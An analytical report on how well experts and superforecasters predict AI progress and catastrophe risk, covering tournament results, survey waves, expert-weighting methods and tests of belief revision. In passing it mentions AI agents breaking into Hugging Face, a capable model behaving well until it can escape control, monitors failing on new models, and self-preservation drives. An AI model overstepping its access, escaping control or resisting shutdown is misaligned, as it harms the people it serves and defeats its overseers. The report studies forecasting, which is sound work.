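The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a direct comparison between subject experts and proven forecasters. Between June and October 2022, 169 people from the two groups made forecasts on 172 questions about threats to humanity, 38 of which had been settled by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

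| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view over the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so misjudging that would make all four forecasts wrong. If they are counted as a single result, using each group's average probability (24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters), the evidence favours the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

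Experts may have forecast AI more accurately than superforecasters because specialists expect more of the technology they work on, rather than because they knew more about AI. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

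Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, though, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There is only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and it did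 not beat the trend rule.

### Forecasts a year or so ahead

Experts on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel have continued to underestimate AI progress. In late 2025 they forecast the best score that any AI system would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competition programming problems that Olympiad medallists helped create. *LiveCodeBench Pro* reports that when the benchmark was created, the best model solved none of the hard problems without external tools. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

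Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the score the median expert had forecast for five years later. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute says the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. GPT-5.2 was scored on an earlier set of problems, from the third quarter of 2025. The institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher whatever the scores on later sets, which might be harder.

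A reader commented that this set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Before that, the four leading models had each solved one, covering three different problems in all, so the new model added two to that total. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would still solve at least five out of 15 about one time in twenty, and the best of several such models would do so more often. The forecast was too low for the question as the institute wrote it, but the result is weaker evidence that the experts had underestimated AI's general ability by a factor of two.

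A different group predicted benchmark results much more accurately. The project AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through social media and its newsletter, to forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. They were mostly early in their careers and unusually concerned about AI. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The research group Epoch AI reports their results in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

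| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; the human reference score is 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
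| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25%, up from a previous best of 2%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast submitted before the announcement was about 30 points too low, while the median submitted afterwards was about 10 points too high. These errors largely cancelled out when the organisers combined the answers.

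AI revenue was almost double the median forecast, even though these forecasters expected faster progress than almost anyone. One of them wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that their own forecasts had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, whereas AI enthusiasts are usually accused of the opposite.

Participants could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The share of ranges that contained it varied from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified, and averaged about 77% over the seven questions. This average is close to the ideal 80%, but it is based on only seven outcomes. Slower revenue growth alone would have made dozens of forecasters look better calibrated.

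The questions most relevant to safety were about OpenAI's own risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many participants doubted that models would soon give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to each question.

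People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as well as those who expected it later. The later group scored slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance. Three staff members at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts very rapid AI development, did well, placing 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They did best on Cybench and public concern, and worst where they overestimated AI's performance on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench.

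### How little a few outcomes prove

Luck has a large effect on any record this short, especially for unlikely events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to each of 20 unrelated events. If she is calibrated, there is a 92% chance that two or fewer will happen. If the true rate is 20%, four times what she said, that chance is still 21%.

Someone who first thought rates of 5% and 20% equally plausible, and then learned that two or fewer of 20 events had happened, should be only 82% confident in the 5% rate. If none had happened, the odds would be 31 to 1 in favour of that rate, but if exactly two had, they would be just 1.4 to 1. Reliably telling the two rates apart takes many more events. With 100, the probability that ten or fewer happen is 99% at a rate of 5% and less than 1% at a rate of 20%.

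Comparing two forecasters is no easier. If an event has true probability *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the expected Brier penalty is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first part of the penalty is unavoidable. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) notes that it is the same for every contestant in a tournament, so only the second part reflects skill. The second part is often small. Suppose a tournament covers 100 events that each have a 50% chance of happening. Ines forecasts 50% every time, which is exactly right, and Jakob forecasts either 45% or 55% at random. Ines's expected penalty is 0.25 per question and Jakob's is 0.2525. Ines would beat Jakob in only about 69% of such tournaments.

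*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines skill as performing consistently well relative to others over many questions. The persuasion tournament has only 38 settled questions so far, and the outcomes of several are correlated. Its finding that experts and superforecasters are equally accurate therefore does not rule out that one group is more accurate.

### Whether accurate forecasters worry more or less

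The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. It also divided participants into four groups, from least to most accurate, and found no pattern in their estimates of various risks by 2100. If the participants who were right about the near future had also been more worried about catastrophe, that would have been a reason to take the worried more seriously.

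A score based on 38 questions measures skill poorly, so this result does not show that skill and concern are unrelated. If the true correlation were 0.2, and only a quarter of the variation in scores came from skill and the rest from luck, the correlation in the data would be about 0.1 (0.2 × √0.25). With 169 participants, a correlation has to be about 0.15 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The study could therefore have detected a strong relationship, but probably not a weak one.

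In the four AI results, experts were less wrong than superforecasters about how fast AI would improve. The experts had also given much higher estimates of extinction from AI. Anyone who thinks superforecasters gave lower estimates because they expected slow progress now has reason to trust those estimates less. But fast progress doesn't mean alignment will fail, because someone could have predicted every benchmark correctly and still believe that developers will keep control of their systems.

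More resolved questions will help show how accurate the forecasters are. The tournament's next batch resolves in 2030 and includes whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute also plans to identify the expert panelists who were most accurate on questions like LiveCodeBench Pro and see what else they believe.

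### Why skill at forecasting benchmarks may not carry over

Levermore cites some evidence that people who forecast well on one topic tend to do so on others. He found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also do so over several decades. There are reasons to expect them to lose at least part of their skill over the longer period.

Forecasters can predict benchmark scores by extending the trend in past scores, and in the tournament that simple method did at least as well as the participants' combined judgement. No one has a similar series of results for alignment techniques on systems whose work people can't check. Results from weaker systems might form a trend, but researchers disagree about whether that trend will continue.

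Short-term scoring also favors people who expect nothing unusual. Someone who always predicted no change would have done well in the tournament, but would also give no chance to a catastrophe that has never happened. Their scores would stay excellent until the catastrophe happened, however large the risk had been.

Forecasters improve partly by finding out when they were wrong. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe existential risk as an area with slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". A proxy is a question that can be settled soon and whose answer is evidence about the long-run outcome. A benchmark score may be a good proxy for how soon very capable AI will arrive but a poor one for whether it will be aligned.

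Even in politics, long-range forecasts can take decades to check. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts that specialists made in 1988 and 1997 about national borders and which countries would have nuclear weapons, some of which could not be settled until 2022. The researchers deliberately chose slow-moving matters with known causes, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Whether alignment techniques will scale is harder to forecast, because AI is changing quickly and researchers in the field disagree about what would cause a technique to fail.

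### Cooke's method: weighting experts by test questions

One way to use a record of accuracy is to give more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known version of this method, often called the classical model.

The organisers write test questions, usually ten or more, from the experts' own field. The organisers know the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. Experts answer these along with the questions the organisers want answered. For each quantity, they give a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These three values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

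The organisers then compare these percentages with what happened. If *s* is the share of true answers that fell in a range, *p* is the share that should have, and *N* is the number of test questions, they calculate

*D* = 2*N* × the sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the four ranges

An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least as large as theirs by chance. Suppose two experts each answer 20 test questions. The truth falls between the first expert's low and high values 16 times and between the second's 10 times, while a perfectly calibrated expert would average 18. For both experts, the hits and misses are split evenly above and below the middle value. The first expert scores 0.62 and the second about 0.00014.

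Scoring calibration alone would reward people for giving very wide ranges, so the method also has an information score, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrow. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight. If the two experts above gave equally narrow ranges, the first would get more than 4,000 times the weight of the second, even without a cut-off. The organisers then use the weights to average the experts' answers to the real questions, and in practice one or two people often determine most of the result.

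Researchers have used the method for subjects including volcanic eruptions, nuclear safety, food poisoning and the melting of ice sheets. In most of these studies, the weighted combination did better on the test questions than a plain average of the experts. Critics objected that researchers had used the same questions to set the weights and judge the result, which gives the method an unfair advantage. When researchers used some of the test questions to set the weights and the others to judge the combination, its lead shrank, but it still did better than the plain average more often than not. This record is fairly good, but it covers only test questions, and the answers to the questions that mattered often remained unknown.

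For alignment, the organisers would first have to find suitable test questions. They could hide faults in a model and ask what share of them a team of auditors will find, or ask how much a monitor's success rate will fall on the next generation of models. These questions have numerical answers that would be known within months. But employees of the leading AI companies may already know unpublished results, which would make them look like skilled forecasters. The questions also go out of date quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their maximum scores within two years of release.

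Test questions also need to resemble the real one, which is much harder to arrange. Suppose two researchers, Karin and Lars, both expect today's oversight methods to work well on the next few generations of models. Karin thinks the methods will stop working once people can no longer follow what the models are doing, and Lars thinks they will keep working. They would answer every question about the next few generations identically, so Cooke's method would give them the same weight, however many test questions the organisers used.

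The organisers might compare their forecasts using weak-to-strong experiments, which imitate the gap in ability by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. If Karin expected supervision to get steadily worse as the gap widened and Lars didn't, one of them would predict the results more accurately. The experiments wouldn't help if Karin's real concern was that a very capable model would behave well until it had a chance to escape control, because she and Lars could then predict the same laboratory results.

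## How stated views change over time

Nobody can yet check a forecast about catastrophe against the outcome, but forecasters revise their estimates, and those revisions can be more or less reasonable. The first difficulty is telling whether anyone has changed their mind, because when a survey's results change from one year to the next, the respondents have usually changed too.

### The four ESPAI waves

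Respondents have given an earlier date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in each new wave of ESPAI. They gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 wave, by about 2060 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in 2024. Portfolio.hu points out that the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18. Eight of those 27 years passed between the first and last of these waves, and the other 19 come from the earlier forecast date.

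Nearly all of the change came after 2022. The date moved by 13 years between the 2022 wave and the next one, which Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023, and by another five years by December 2024. ChatGPT's release between the 2022 and 2023 waves is the obvious explanation, though the timing alone can't confirm it.

Respondents' views may also have changed more between 2016 and 2022 than the small change in their forecast dates suggests. Suppose someone thinks HLMI has the same chance of arriving in each year, provided it hasn't arrived already. Unless they change their mind, the date by which they give it a 50% chance will always be the same number of years away, so a forecast of 2061 made in 2016 would become 2067 in 2022. Respondents who still said about 2060 may therefore have come to expect somewhat faster progress in AI.

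On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%, so at least a quarter of respondents still gave 1% or less. The middle half of the answers spanned 24 percentage points, up from 19 in 2023, so the higher median doesn't mean researchers were closer to agreement.

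The doubling also looks less dramatic when compared with the effect of wording. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. The 2024 figure, 51% across three versions of the question, matches the top of the range that different wordings produced a year earlier.

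### Whether anyone changed their mind

ESPAI's questions are almost identical in each wave, but the respondents differ. The 2022 wave had 738 participants from two publication venues. In 2023, Grace and colleagues invited authors from six venues and got 2,778 participants.

A wider sample can change a survey's result even if nobody changes their mind. For example, the first wave might cover only theorists, 40% of whom put the risk at 10% or more. The second wave might add twice as many engineers as theorists, with 55% of the engineers putting the risk at 10% or more and every theorist answering as before. The overall share would rise to 50%, and the median would rise from below 10% to about 10%.

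The 2023 and 2024 waves drew on the same six venues, but the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. On the general question in 2023, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If worried researchers had become 17% more likely to reply, relative to the others, that alone would have raised the share to 51%. The invitees also change, because each wave's sample consists of people who published in the previous year, so newcomers to the field replace people who have stopped publishing.

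The 13-year change in the HLMI date is probably too large for these effects to explain fully, but they could easily explain the change in the median risk. Some researchers must have received invitations to both waves, and the organisers could learn a lot by comparing the answers of those who replied to both.

### What a panel adds

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people over time in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In spring 2026 it repeated a question for the first time, about nine months after first asking it. The question was how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

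Each panellist divided 100% probability among the levels, which gives an expected level for each person. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. The level they most often gave the highest probability changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

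In the panel, about 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one level, and 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. Two surveys of different people would have found a small rise in the average, but could not have shown that about a quarter of individuals had moved more than one level, some up and some down.

Following the same people also measures change more precisely, because most of the variation in survey answers comes from lasting differences between respondents. If people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8, a panel of 264 people measures the average change as precisely as two separate samples of 1,320 people each.

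But panels also have weaknesses. People who drop out may differ from those who stay, and someone who remembers their last answer may repeat it to seem consistent. LEAP members answer questions about AI every month, so after a year they have probably thought about its future much more than a typical colleague.

### The panel's forecasts of catastrophe

Expecting AI to have a larger impact doesn't mean expecting a worse one, since a technology of the millennium could be very good or very bad. In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article gives the following medians.

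| Catastrophe caused by AI | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| By 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| By 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

These answers are a baseline for later waves rather than a measure of change. The closest earlier figures come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about the same death toll. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% probability by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. Since then, the superforecasters' figure has hardly changed, while the experts' has fallen by more than half.

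The tournament and LEAP surveyed quite different groups of experts, so comparing them doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The tournament recruited people to forecast threats to humanity, while LEAP's experts also include industry leaders and economists. Over part of the same period, the ESPAI median doubled. Depending on which two surveys they compared, someone could use real numbers to report that experts were growing either more or less worried.

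The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for forecasts that assumed slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. A forecaster who accepts both figures, and thinks slow progress has an 80% chance and rapid progress 20%, should put the total probability at 3.6%. If a year of new models persuades her that the two are equally likely, her total should rise to 6%, even if her opinion of every alignment technique stays the same.

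The Forecasting Research Institute has since begun a series that updates far more often. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which a group of leading language models forecasts catastrophic events. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) reports that the models put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Survey fatigue doesn't affect models, but developers keep replacing them. As with ESPAI, this makes changes in the forecast hard to interpret, because when a newer model joins the group, a change could come from events or from the new model.

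### Researchers who revised in public

Individual researchers sometimes explain why they changed their minds. Their estimates are hard to compare because they concern different events over different periods.

| Who, in 2026 | Event | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Dalrymple, January | Human extinction caused by AI | No further progress on alignment | 5–8%, down from 40–50% |
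| Paul Christiano, interview with Patel | AI takeover | The next year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Paul Christiano, September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | "The very near term" | "Meaningful risk" |
| Evan Hubinger, September | Human extinction caused by AI | The next decade | Above 10% |

Dalrymple's revision is the largest and has the most direct bearing on whether current techniques will scale. He was encouraged by how well aligned current models had turned out to be. Transformer attaches the condition about no further progress only to the new figure. If the old figure allowed for future discoveries, Dalrymple changed his mind by more than the difference between the two figures, because his old figure would have been higher without those discoveries.

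Adrià Garriga-Alonso gave no probability. He quit his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on alignment. Quitting a job is a bigger step than changing a number, so there is little reason to doubt that he meant it. But a resignation shows only that a person thinks their own work won't help much, and someone who considered the problem hopeless might resign too. He counts as an optimist because of his stated reasons, which are that models pick up human values from text and that developers can fail many times and recover.

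Christiano moved in the other direction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon. In interviews that year, he said his main reasons for concern were the speed of progress and the attack on Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that by November he thought there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that killed very large numbers of people, or of a government being overthrown. He sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

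It is hard to say how far Christiano's view moved between September and November. "Meaningful" and "reasonable" could each mean 3% or 30%, and a disaster could kill many people without humans permanently losing control of AI.

Hubinger may not have revised his view. He posted his estimate after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could do so, which sounds more like a belief he already held than a new one. He had called alignment hard and unsolved in his late-2025 essay, because people will have to oversee systems smarter than themselves.

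In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon claimed that senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, the many warnings that followed his resignation partly reflect a greater willingness to speak. Anonymous surveys repeated with the same people could distinguish this from a change in views, since researchers who had been hiding their fear would have had less reason to hide it there.

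Dalrymple and Garriga-Alonso changed their stated views before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Christiano and Hubinger made their September statements afterward. The two pairs were therefore responding to partly different evidence, and Dalrymple's January figure doesn't show what he thought by autumn.

Some of the evidence behind later revisions is not public. In a November report described by Mother Jones, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded that AI development at Anthropic was already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important data. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but called for much more concrete evidence. Outsiders can't check whether the redacted data justify the alarm of researchers like Cotra. Mother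 Jones adds that even among people who fear an AI takeover, most think the extreme dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months.

### How reports change the event or the deadline

Reporting can also change an estimate. The body of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* correctly gives Hubinger's period as the next decade, but the summary above it gives "this decade", which was Coxon's deadline. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 1% a year, but a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would be about 2.4% a year.

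Descriptions of Dario Amodei's 25% estimate have changed in a similar way. Transformer quotes him as giving that chance to things going "really, really badly". When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its dashboard, it described the figure as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Things could go really badly without humans becoming extinct, so a reader who saw both accounts might think Amodei had become more pessimistic.

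Harford, drawing on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work, recommends tying every forecast to an objective measure and a deadline. That would also make revisions easier to follow, since a later figure could be compared with an earlier one for the same event by the same date.

### What a reasonable revision looks like

A person who knows that tomorrow's news will raise their estimate should raise it today. More exactly, a person's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think they are to hold each one.

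Suppose Nils gives a 40% chance that a monitoring technique will fail on the next generation of models. He is waiting for the results of a trial. A bad result would raise his estimate to 80%, and a good one would lower it to 20%. His 40% is consistent with this only if he thinks a bad result has a one-in-three chance, because a third of 80 plus two-thirds of 20 is 40. If he thinks a bad result is more likely than that, his current estimate is too low.

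A forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of their own next change, because a small move one way can be very likely if a large move the other way is possible. The common rule that nobody should be able to do this is therefore not quite right. If Hubinger's risk were exactly 10% over ten years and the same every year, he would have about a 99% chance of getting through the first year safely, and the risk for the remaining nine years would then be about 9%. The 1% chance of catastrophe in the first year balances this small, likely fall. A forecaster whose number drifts down through quiet years may be reasonable, provided the deadline stays the same.

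In 2021 the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this idea into a test that compares how much a person's probability has moved with how much uncertainty the person has lost. Movement is the sum of the squared changes at each revision. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the person's probability, so it is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If the person revises rationally, movement should equal the uncertainty lost, on average.

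The reason takes only a few lines. Let *p* be the old probability and *q* the new one, which the person does not yet know. The expected squared movement is

E[(*q* − *p*)²] = E[*q*²] − *p*²

because the average of *q* is *p*. The expected fall in uncertainty is

*p*(1 − *p*) − E[*q*(1 − *q*)] = E[*q*²] − *p*²

for the same reason. Someone whose probability keeps swinging without getting any closer to 0% or 100% moves more than they learn, which suggests that they overreact to news. Someone who becomes nearly certain after very little movement probably reacts too slowly.

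The test is attractive here because it doesn't require knowing the outcome. A forecast of extinction will never get a useful Brier score, but a series of revisions to it can still be checked for consistency.

Dalrymple, for example, went from 45% to 6.5%, taking the middle of each range. The squared movement is 0.385², or 0.148. His uncertainty fell from 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475 to 0.065 × 0.935 = 0.0608, a drop of 0.187. The squared movement is slightly smaller than the drop in uncertainty, which on its face suggests that, if anything, he was too slow to change his mind.

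But one case doesn't prove much, since the two quantities only need to match on average. For example, Olga is rational and starts with an estimate of 6.5%. She expects news that has about a 14% chance of raising her estimate to 45% and will otherwise lower it to zero.

| Olga's new estimate | Chance | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 14.4% | 0.148 | −0.187 |
| 0% | 85.6% | 0.004 | 0.061 |
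| Average | | 0.025 | 0.025 |

If her estimate rises, she seems to have badly overreacted, because she has moved a long way and become less certain. If it falls to zero, she seems to have reacted too little. Only the average over both possibilities shows that she is doing nothing wrong.

There is also a simpler reason why Dalrymple's figures reveal so little. For a single revision, movement minus the fall in uncertainty works out as

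(*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*)

The test score is always zero for anyone who starts at 50%, so they pass whatever their next estimate is. Dalrymple started close to 50% and would have come close to passing with almost any new estimate. The test is more informative about people who start near 0% or 100%, and about people who have revised their estimates many times.

A fair test would therefore need many revisions, including small ones, as well as decisions to leave an estimate unchanged. Journalists report the dramatic changes, so a collection of press stories would overstate how much estimates move. The revisions would also need to follow different pieces of news. If a thousand researchers all raised their estimates after the same incident, that would be closer to one observation than to a thousand. The rise in both groups' averages in LEAP may likewise reflect a single unusually eventful nine-month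 period.

A person can pass the test and still be wrong. Someone who says 10% every year passes because neither their estimate nor their uncertainty changes, but they have learned nothing. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that today's estimates of existential risk are no more rigorous than those of 2024. The test can't settle that dispute, because it could show that researchers were revising consistently even if their starting point was little better than a guess.

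### What one evening did to an audience

One small study recorded people's estimates immediately before and after they heard an argument. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety, before the audience asked questions. Nobody argued the opposite case, so the event was not a formal debate.

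In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares matched 89 people's answers to anonymous polls taken before and after the event. Of these people, 29 raised their estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment, 6 lowered it and 54 stayed in the same band. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

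Those who knew least about the subject changed most.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is roughly what one would expect if the argument was new to some of the audience and familiar to the rest. Someone who has heard an argument many times should already have taken it into account. The fall among self-described experts comes from only two people, so it could be chance.

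The audience also became more confident. The share who were "very" or "completely" confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%. Those whose estimates rose more also tended to gain more confidence, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs. But a one-sided argument could have the same effect by making the matter seem simpler than it is.

Augenblick and Rabin's test is of little use here because so many in the audience began near 50%. The direction of the changes is more informative. Anyone who buys a ticket to hear Soares discuss a book with that title can guess which way he will argue, and should discount the talk accordingly. If such talks nearly always raise the audience's estimates, listeners aren't discounting enough. One talk can't show this, because Soares may have been more persuasive than a reasonable listener would have expected.

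Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, so people may also have given a higher number to be polite, or because they had guessed what the organisers hoped to find. A stronger experiment would assign people at random to hear either Soares or an equally able optimist. If both audiences moved several points towards their speaker's view, that would be better evidence that a persuasive speaker can change people's answers than that either speaker was right about AI. The second Harvard poll came straight after the event, when the argument was still fresh, so the organisers could also ask again a few months later.

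## Why experts disagree, and whether argument brings them closer

One evening of argument changed many minds in the Harvard audience, but experts who argued with each other for months barely changed their views. Whether that counts against the experts depends on why they disagreed.

### Where two different numbers can come from

Suppose Petra puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 20% and Rolf puts it at 0.1%. They may be answering different questions, if Petra counts permanent rule by machines as a catastrophe and Rolf counts only extinction. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. Someone could reasonably say one in six when asked how confident they are that a star will come up, but might say four in six when asked whether a star *could* come up. If Petra and Rolf disagree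 for this kind of reason, a precise definition should bring them together, provided they also answer in the same format, since the "1 in X" wording moved answers by a factor of nearly a million.

They may also have seen different evidence. If Petra works at an AI company and knows about failed tests it hasn't published, showing Rolf the results should narrow their disagreement.

Argument would help much less if experts started from very different assumptions. By Bayes' rule, a person's new odds are their old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Suppose Petra initially put the chance of catastrophe at 2.4% and Rolf put it at 0.01%, and both think the evidence is ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming. Petra ends up at 20% and Rolf at 0.1%. Her estimate is still 200 times his, even though they agree about the evidence.

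Or they may have different standards of proof. Petra might accept a careful argument about systems that don't exist yet, while only a demonstration of the dangerous behaviour would persuade Rolf.

Finally, they may have different interests. Petra's funding may depend on people taking the risk seriously, and Rolf may own shares in an AI company. This can matter even if both are honest, because people look harder for flaws in arguments they want to be wrong.

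Each of these causes has a different remedy, so an attempt to bring experts together is also a rough test of which causes matter.

### What researchers know about the safety arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people and got 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those invited had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The others included about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship during which Field ran the survey. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from that fellowship.

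Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field drew the statements from objections that AI researchers raised in 42 earlier interviews. Seven of the statements appear here, and in them AGI means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Agreed, all respondents | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
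|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
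| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that the risks are overstated and that an off switch will always work. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop drives of its own. But Field found this pattern by checking which answers went together, and answers can be correlated without people forming two camps, just as height and weight are correlated without people falling into two types. At least 20% of respondents must have held views from both sides, since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated.

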